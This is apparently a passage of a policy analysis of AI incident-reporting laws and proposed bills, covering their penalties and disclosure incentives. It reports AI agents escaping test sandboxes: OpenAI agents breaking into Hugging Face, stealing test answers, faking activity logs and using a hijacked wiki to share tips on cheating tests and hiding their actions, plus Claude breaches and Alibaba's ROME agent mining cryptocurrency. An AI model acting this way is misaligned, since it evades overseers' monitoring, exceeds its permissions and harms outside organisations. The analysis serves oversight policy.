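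For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, restricted investigators' direct contact with the company and limited which employees could see the findings. Lawyers also refused to share written findings with insurers and regulators, and increasingly told investigators not to write a final report.

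Interviews can't show how common each practice is. But these practices hurt the company as well as the public, because the staff repairing a network may never get a full account of how the attackers got in.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the confidentiality of material from an investigation whether or not a lawyer directed the work, so companies would no longer need to route everything through one. In exchange, a company that suffered an attack would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. The protection resembles the use restrictions in aviation, except that it comes with this duty to disclose.

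AI developers could adopt the same habits, though nobody seems to have done a comparable study of them. Routine evaluations are hard to bring under privilege because developers run them for ordinary business reasons. The danger is greater after an alarming result, when a lawyer might take over the follow-up, ask the testers to give their conclusions by phone, and keep the details from engineers who could have fixed the model. Privilege protects communications rather than the underlying facts, so a regulator could limit the damage by requiring developers to save the prompts, settings and outputs of every safety test.

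Insurers could help as well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major AI claim. A company that wanted a $50 million payout would then have a good reason to write one. But near misses and dangerous findings don't usually lead to claims, so these reports would leave out much of what regulators need.

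Voluntary accounts can also lack detail for reasons unrelated to privilege. OpenAI published a summary of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) list what was still unknown, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had received and whether anything similar had happened before. They don't criticize OpenAI for these gaps, since it had volunteered the summary, and they note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

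### A duty to test

Arnold and Llerena argue that if a company must report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, the company gains by skipping it or doing it badly. They conclude that a reporting duty can avoid this incentive only if the law sets minimum requirements. Polinsky and Shavell make a similar theoretical argument that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, because the duty to disclose could no longer reduce the amount of testing.

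A regulator can also catch a skipped test much more easily than a hidden result. If developers must submit a record of each required test, a missing record is obvious. In the example at the start of this section, the chance of detection would be close to 1, so a fine slightly above $3 million would be enough to deter skipping the test. Such a fine is far easier to defend in court than the very large penalties a regulator needs to deter concealment when discovery is unlikely.

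However, the developer can run a poor test. Suppose a quick version costs $0.2 million and detects the flaw only 10% of the time when it is present. On average, the developer pays $0.2 million for the test, $0.6 million for the flaws it finds and $3.6 million for accidents from those it misses, or $4.4 million in total. The full test costs $7 million. A developer that faces a fine only for not testing will choose the quick version, and it will have a reassuring result to show the regulator.

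AI evaluations are easy to weaken in this way. A model may fail at a dangerous task because it can't do it, or because the testers gave it too few attempts or poor tools, or used a version trained to refuse. Short tests can also miss dangers. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some new models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, told the paper that some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into the tests. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That may well be true of many tests, but outsiders can't easily check whether a faster test is as good.

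Minimum requirements would therefore have to cover the quality of tests as well as whether developers run them. A regulator might specify how long testers get and whether they can use a version of the model without its safeguards. It might also have outsiders repeat a sample of the tests. Such requirements would still miss some dangers. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. AI changes much faster than these products, so a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to revise reporting rules as the risks become clearer, and testing rules would need the same flexibility.

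Insurers could impose similar requirements by contract. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require evaluations and red-teaming, and use the scores to set prices. A developer would then have to test to get cover. If testing were optional, a developer that expected a bad score might skip it.

Tests can cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. The company had switched off some safeguards for the test. A developer that never ran such an evaluation would have had no breach to disclose, but would have known less about its model. It is reasonable to punish a company for failing to contain a dangerous test, since outsiders suffer the harm. But if the penalty grew with how alarming the model's behavior was, it would fall hardest on the developers that tested most thoroughly.

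### Reports on a schedule

Many safety reports accompany the launch of a model, which can discourage testing. In the last row of the table, where a bad result also delays a profitable launch, the penalty for skipping the test has to rise from 3 to 7. According to Arnold and Llerena, organizations including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, favor periodic reports instead, arguing that these save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. A periodic report can also cover models that a company uses internally and may never sell.

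Tying reports to launches also lets a company argue about what counts as a launch. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it had held back the card because the release was experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither case shows that a company was hiding a bad result, and a less capable model may need less testing. But in both cases, the developer decided whether a report was due. If a report on every highly capable model were due on the first day of each quarter, companies would have less to argue about.

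A quarterly report would be far too slow for some discoveries. Arnold and Llerena would keep rapid reporting for the small share of incidents that need an immediate response from the authorities. If writing a full report would interfere with containing the problem, the developer could send a short notice first and the details later.

Companies could still delay disclosure by almost three months if they ran their most worrying tests just after a report was due. The delay would do little harm if they spent it repairing the model. It would do much more harm if they were already using the model in their own work, so a regulator would probably want immediate notice of any dangerous finding about a model in use, even a model not yet released to customers.

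## What must AI developers report now, and what are they punished for?

California already requires something close to the periodic reports METR favors. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must also report the most serious incidents soon after discovering them. New York and Illinois will impose nearly the same duties from January 1, 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Congress is considering federal rules but has enacted none.

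The three American laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. They share most of their definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model for state laws. Europe's rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, the AI Act. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds detailed commitments for companies that choose to sign it.

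| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
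| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
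| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception by a model | Only some cases of deception by a model | Only some cases of deception by a model | Some security breaches, under the Code |
| Test results | Summaries at launch and about every three months | Summaries at launch and about every three months | Summaries at launch and about every three months | Risk report to the AI Office around launch, under the Code |
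| Promised leniency for self-disclosure | None | None | None | None |

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. A developer must report any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who copies them has the model.
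- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The event doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's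 share price does not count as property damage.

Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's best model and nobody is hurt, the developer has no incident to report under the state laws. The duty begins only if the theft later results in a death or an injury, when a warning is much less useful. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control and destroys $400 million of other companies' data would also not meet the definition if it injured nobody, because the damage is below $1 billion. California's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which counts property damage from stolen weights.

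The California Legislature gave a broader reason for the reporting rule than this definition suggests. It found that timely reports help the government respond if models develop advanced capabilities that may pose a threat, and a capability can appear without injuring anyone. The legislature did not explain why it required harm in most cases, but the requirement keeps the number of reports small and spares companies from deciding which unusual but harmless events matter. A death is also much easier to prove than a near miss.

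### Deception inside and outside a test

The mock pharmacy shows how hard the deception trigger could be to apply. The agent cancelled orders and then deleted the record. If the testers were checking whether the agent would cover its tracks, the exemption for evaluations would apply and the developer would have no incident to report. If they only wanted to know how well it ordered medicines, the exemption might not apply. The developer would then have to decide whether the agent had deceived it to subvert its monitoring, and whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Cancelling insulin orders is far less serious than killing 50 people, but an agent that hides its actions in a pharmacy may also hide them in more dangerous settings. The company's lawyers would probably advise that it had nothing to report.

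The exemption is sensible because, without it, a developer might have to file an incident report every time its red team succeeded, which would give it one more reason not to test. But the most careful tests for deception are designed to elicit it, so the state will receive few of their results in incident reports.

The state may learn of those results in other ways. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state the regular summaries about internal use. In California the developer can choose any reasonable schedule for these summaries, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

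Both routes cover only catastrophic risks, so a developer could omit the pharmacy result by deciding that it did not bear on one. They also call for summaries rather than test logs, and a developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that finds something alarming when testing a model and shelves the model without using it may never have to tell anyone.

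None of the three states has a separate channel for reporting near misses. New York comes closest to being able to add one, because its law lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. The law gives information gathered after a critical safety incident as one example, but the office is not limited to the examples listed.

### When the clock starts

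The California and Illinois deadlines differ in length and can also start at different times. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Illinois gives it 72 hours from when it learns enough to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Suppose engineers see strong signs on June 1 that a model has tampered with its monitoring, and they confirm it on June 11. The Illinois deadline is June 4. The developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on June 11, which would make the California deadline June 26.

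New York requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A company might argue that the "or" lets it choose the later date, but the reasonable-belief wording would then have little effect.

A short deadline produces a less detailed report, but the state laws require little detail anyway. On the reporting form, developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They may amend the report as they learn more, so they can admit early on that they are unsure. These laws don't require developers to find the root cause or propose a repair, both of which an airline must do when it uses the FAA's disclosure program.

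### Mostly fines for silence

A critical safety incident does not, by itself, make a developer liable for a fine under any of the three state laws. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that does one of these things:

- It fails to publish or send a required document.
- It makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own safety practices.
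- It fails to report an incident as the law requires.
- It fails to follow its own frontier AI framework, the published plan in which it describes how it manages catastrophic risk.

Illinois adds a penalty for failing to hire an independent auditor.

Only the penalty for breaking the framework resembles a fine for the underlying safety failure. Suppose a developer's framework states that two engineers must approve any test with internet access. One engineer approves a test alone, and the model escapes and injures someone. The developer could owe up to $1 million for breaking its own rule, and an honest incident report might reveal that it had done so. A company can reduce the risk of a fine by following its framework, or by writing one that promises very little. New York makes it harder to write a vague framework because a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject,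 while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" each one.

The penalties barely distinguish between staying silent, reporting late and lying. A late report is a failure to report as the law requires, so it has the same maximum penalty as no report, and that maximum doesn't rise with each day of delay. A developer that has missed California's deadline by a day therefore has little financial reason to hurry, except that a court might treat a short delay as less severe. A false statement also has the same maximum as silence, though a court could penalize both if a company hid an incident and then misled the public about it.

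The ban on false statements doesn't apply to a mistaken statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This exception is the closest these laws come to a safe harbor, but it doesn't cover the conduct that a developer reports.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three states cover only large developers. A smaller developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue, faces no fine under these laws for failing to report.

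### What a $1 million fine can achieve

In the earlier notation, a company reports when R + D < p(F + C + D). The state laws set F, the fine for the event, at zero unless the event involved a breach of the framework, and the same goes for R, the fine after a report. The fine for failing to report is a concealment penalty, C. A company with no other breach to hide will therefore report when D < p(C + D), which is the same as

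D < pC / (1 − p).

The table shows how high the other costs of disclosure (D, in millions of dollars) can be before silence becomes cheaper. These figures apply if the authorities would impose the maximum fine.

| Chance of discovery | Fine of 1 | Fine of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 27 |

A repeat violation in New York or Illinois carries a maximum penalty of $3 million. A developer that hid one incident from all three states could also owe up to $3 million in total, if each state treated it as a single first violation.

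So the states have chosen the right kind of penalty but set the amount very low. A fine for silence alone cannot discourage an honest report, whereas a fine for the accident could. But when the chance of discovery is one in ten, a $1 million fine outweighs only $111,000 in other costs of disclosure. A frontier developer could spend more than that on lawyers in a week. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the fine is 0.005% of that revenue.

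More companies will probably comply than the arithmetic implies. Breaking a clear legal duty is different from declining to volunteer information, and customers, employees and courts may all punish it. The data breach laws that Kesari studied seem to have reduced identity theft even though they did not guarantee that every company would disclose its breaches. But these pressures also depend on someone discovering the violation.

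Illinois may do more by raising the chance of discovery than by raising the fine. From 2028, a large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this the state's most notable addition. However, the audit covers the law's section on frameworks and public statements, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor could still come across a hidden incident, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

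### Who can use the report

None of the three state laws has a use restriction like the FAA's promise not to use NASA's reports against pilots. The laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, which keeps the reports from journalists and competitors. But they don't stop an attorney general from using a developer's report as evidence that the developer broke its framework or made a false statement.

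California most clearly separates the office that receives reports from the officials who punish. Its Office of Emergency Services cannot fine anyone, though it may pass reports to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government. New York's office may also pass reports to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. In Illinois, developers report directly to the attorney general, who alone can sue for the act's main penalties. Wei and Heim's warning about candor and fines seems to apply most strongly in Illinois.

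The exemption from public records laws also does little to protect developers from private lawsuits. People injured by a model cannot sue for a breach of the New York or Illinois reporting law, but all three states preserve other legal rights and duties. An injured person could sue for negligence and ask a court to order the developer to hand over its copy of the report, so the part of D that comes from litigation remains.

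Each state will publish anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's reports begin in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may be able to guess which company an incident involves, especially if it made the news.

### Europe's larger fines

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.

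A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This is much broader than the American definition, because a single death qualifies even if nobody stole the model or lost control of it. But like most of the American triggers, it requires harm, so it leaves out near misses.

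The Code of Practice fills part of that gap and replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines. A company that signs it agrees to send a first report within these periods after learning that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights out
- 10 days for a death
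- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

Signatories must therefore report the stolen model in Europe within five days, even if nobody has been hurt, although California's incident rule would not cover it. They also agree to give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, including evaluation results, around the time they release the model. Several of the largest developers have signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta declined, so it has to follow the AI Act but not the Code's timetable.

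The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. Unlike the state laws, the AI Act allows fines of this size for failing to assess and reduce systemic risks or to protect a model from theft. The same maximum applies to failing to report and to giving misleading answers to the Commission's questions.

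This affects careful and careless companies differently. Suppose the chance of discovery is 0.1 and D is €50 million. The Commission would fine a company €540 million for hiding an incident and a further €60 million if poor safeguards had caused it. For a company with good safeguards, reporting costs €50 million and silence costs 0.1 × (540 + 50) = €59 million on average, so it reports. For a company with poor safeguards, reporting costs €110 million, because the report exposes it to the €60 million fine, and silence costs 0.1 × (60 + 540 + 50) = €65 million on average, so it stays silent. The regulator would therefore hear from the companies with good safeguards but not from those with poor ones, which it has more reason to worry about.

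The AI Act doesn't guarantee developers of general-purpose models a reduction in the €60 million if they confess, although such a guarantee would narrow the gap. National authorities setting fines for other breaches of the Act are supposed to consider whether the company reported the violation itself. The rules for the Commission's fines on general-purpose models don't include this factor, although the Commission must take account of commitments a company has made under the Code.

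The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed its main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The postponement also delays the practical effect of a separate duty to report serious incidents involving those systems.

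In November 2026, six countries and ten companies made a looser promise by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines.

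### No known fines so far

No authority appears to have fined a frontier developer for failing to report an incident, reporting late or lying in a report. New York and Illinois cannot yet do so, and the Commission has had the power to fine for only four months. California has had it for a year, but its definition of a reportable incident excludes most of what could go wrong. The absence of fines is therefore very weak evidence about whether developers are complying. California's first annual summary will not resolve the question either, because a low count could mean that few incidents qualified or that companies did not report the ones that did.

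### The FRONTIER Act

When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar, the Daily Herald reported. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the most ambitious federal proposal.

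The bill uses the states' definition of a critical safety incident but deletes the words about death and bodily injury. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, or any loss of control, even if nobody got hurt. They would have 72 hours to tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, or 24 hours to tell the police if someone's life or safety were at imminent risk.

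*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets "loss of control" to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. That would cover many near misses, including escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. But the bill doesn't define the term, so a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it could switch off. The commentary also points out that developers could train models not to attempt escapes, or could accidentally train them to attempt escapes only when nobody is watching, and the number of reports would fall in both cases.

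The maximum penalty for frontier developers of every size is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts separately. A company that hid an incident for 100 days could owe $100 million. At a one-in-ten chance of discovery, that penalty would outweigh $11.1 million of other costs, while California's fine would outweigh $111,000.

A daily fine can discourage a company from reporting an incident once it has missed the deadline. Suppose D is $20 million and the government has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the incident after a year. On the first day, reporting costs $20 million, while a year of silence costs an average of 0.1 × (365 + 20) = $38.5 million, so the company should report. But suppose an executive hid the incident, and the new chief executive learns of it 200 days later. Confessing could now cost $220 million. If the chance of discovery over the following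 year is still one in ten, another year of silence costs an average of 0.1 × (565 + 20) = $58.5 million. The company now has a financial reason to stay silent, because the bill doesn't reduce the fine for a late confession.

Its reporting section contains no safe harbor and no use restriction. The Under Secretary must limit access to reports to officials who need them, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. A developer that reports its own violation might therefore be disclosing it to dozens of officials who could sue over it. The section also doesn't expressly exempt the reports from federal public records law, though the general exemption for confidential business information would probably cover much of their content.

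The bill specifically bans knowingly false statements only in the reports that accompany a model's release. But lying to the government about something material is already a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. An employee who falsified an incident report could therefore go to prison, a far more personal threat than a fine on the company.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no safe harbor elsewhere in the bill, but it describes a new power that could greatly increase D. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal if the Secretary made a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. For a developer that earns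 $30 million a day from a model, a 45-day suspension would cost $1.35 billion in revenue, far more than the fine for failing to report for a few months. The order may well be justified, but the developer would know that its own report could trigger one.

For the biggest companies, outside inspection would offset some of this. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to let a licensed verification organization examine its records and systems. If that organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would meet these thresholds. It also notes that the bill gives the reporting office no power to demand documents or issue subpoenas, so the chance of discovery might stay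 low for other companies.

The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on incident reporting for frontier models, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would file one federal report instead of several state ones. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covered and consult developers and other experts on the reporting thresholds. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The department would have to pass the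 most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* describes a duty to report specific dangerous behaviors and security failures, which might include events that harmed nobody, depending on the thresholds. The maximum fine is $2 million per violation, and each further day without a report counts as a separate violation, so the accumulated fines that discourage a late report could be twice as large as under the FRONTIER Act.

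Moran's bill offers somewhat more protection than the FRONTIER Act's reporting section. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill would shield reports from public disclosure, and filing one would not waive a company's legal protections. That could matter to a company that fears losing legal privilege if it shares an investigation with the government, a fear some lawyers have had since the Capital One case. But the Commerce Department could still use the reports to enforce the law, so the bill lacks the kind of restriction on use that protects pilots.

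Moran also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with the California Democrat Ted Lieu. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to report incidents and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down or slow dangerous models. A company would again have to report to the department that could order its models shut down.

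LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the AI Incident Reporting Act was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which also has the FRONTIER Act. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

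## How have AI incidents come to light, and who would catch a silent developer?

A fine for staying silent matters only if someone discovers what the company kept quiet. Those who discovered incidents in 2026 included a company that had been hacked, volunteers searching the internet, employees who spoke to reporters and, quite often, the developers themselves. California's incident-reporting rule doesn't appear to have made any of these cases public.

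### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was the first to disclose that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It announced on July 16, 2026, that the agent had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own but didn't yet know whose agent it was.

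On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research-only model, had carried out the break-in during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's August technical report dates the break-in to July 11–13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face about some exposed credentials, worked out that the two events were probably connected, and told Hugging Face so.

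Public disclosure came quickly, two days after detection, but OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs long before July 19, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the same technical report. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

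On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, this was still a near miss that only OpenAI could have reported. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have announced the July attack if Hugging Face had said nothing. By then Hugging Face was already reconstructing what had happened, so OpenAI had some reason to expect that the attack would be traced to it.

### Why California law may have required no report

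Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. Arnold and Llerena examined its four triggers and concluded that OpenAI arguably had nothing to report. Only the deception trigger could apply, and the breach would have to meet every part of it.

They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the models may simply have used every means they had, and in July it wasn't known whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exemption for tests designed to elicit the behavior probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk". Nobody was injured, the financial damage was limited, and stealing test answers is far less serious than a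 disaster that kills more than 50 people.

KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exemption fits the wording better.

Arnold and Llerena also object that, under this definition, a company may have to finish an investigation before it knows whether to file an incident report, even though the report is supposed to start that investigation. It may take a full investigation to find out whether the model practiced deception or whether the risk to the public has grown.

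California's officials reached the same practical conclusion. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, outside investigators reported that some of the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That strengthens the case for deception but does little to meet the catastrophic-risk requirement. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

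OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The change may be sincere, but it also serves OpenAI's interests, since the company would be less exposed if every developer had to disclose incidents than if it were one of the few that did.

### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

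OpenAI was less forthcoming about another episode. Starting in May, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, and turned it into a message board. They traded tips for cheating on tests and hiding what they were doing. A moderator began deleting the pages in June, presumably without knowing who had written them.

Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. Their evidence against OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", much of the traffic came from Microsoft servers that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had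 repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people said that efforts to widen the company's investigation had met resistance from others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

Reuters published the story on September 4, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. The company said the episode resembled others it had already disclosed and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behavior (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Within days, independent researchers had identified at least 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorized actions (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

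On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. If OpenAI filed in early August, it told a regulator something it was keeping from the public, which is how a confidential reporting system should work. If it filed after September 4, it did so because of press coverage.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains why it is hard to tell whether the filing was late. The hijacking had caused no demonstrated harm and didn't clearly fit any deadline in the EU's code of practice. The article also notes that the AI Act's duties apply once a model is on the market, so OpenAI could argue that they didn't cover the unreleased research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission has announced no enforcement over the wiki.

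### What Anthropic and Alibaba disclosed

Two days after OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic began checking its own past hacking tests for anything similar. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest case dated from April. Anthropic published the findings on July 30 and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

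Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organizations hadn't noticed what Claude had done. Anthropic apparently hadn't either, until it looked. A penalty for concealment would not have helped, because Anthropic couldn't conceal what it didn't know. Anthropic looked because its competitor OpenAI had disclosed a breach, so the public learned about both incidents as a result of OpenAI's disclosure.

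Meta followed within weeks, admitting that its models had also hacked real systems during testing. About a month earlier, in July, KQED had listed Meta among the developers that had revealed no such events, and cautioned that their silence didn't mean there hadn't been any.

The Alibaba case came out much more quietly. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company were training an experimental agent called ROME when, without being told to do either, it tried to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The researchers first took this for an ordinary break-in and only later traced it to the agent, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized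 crypto mining, researchers say*.

The developer itself disclosed the episode in a long technical paper about training agents, published in December 2025. Anyone who didn't read the paper would have missed it for three months, until Axios, in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), and other outlets reported it in March 2026.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026, the public learned that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. These discoveries were dangerous, but they weren't incidents, because nobody had used the weaknesses to attack anyone. California's incident rule wouldn't have required the companies to report the findings.

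The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg summarized the story in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

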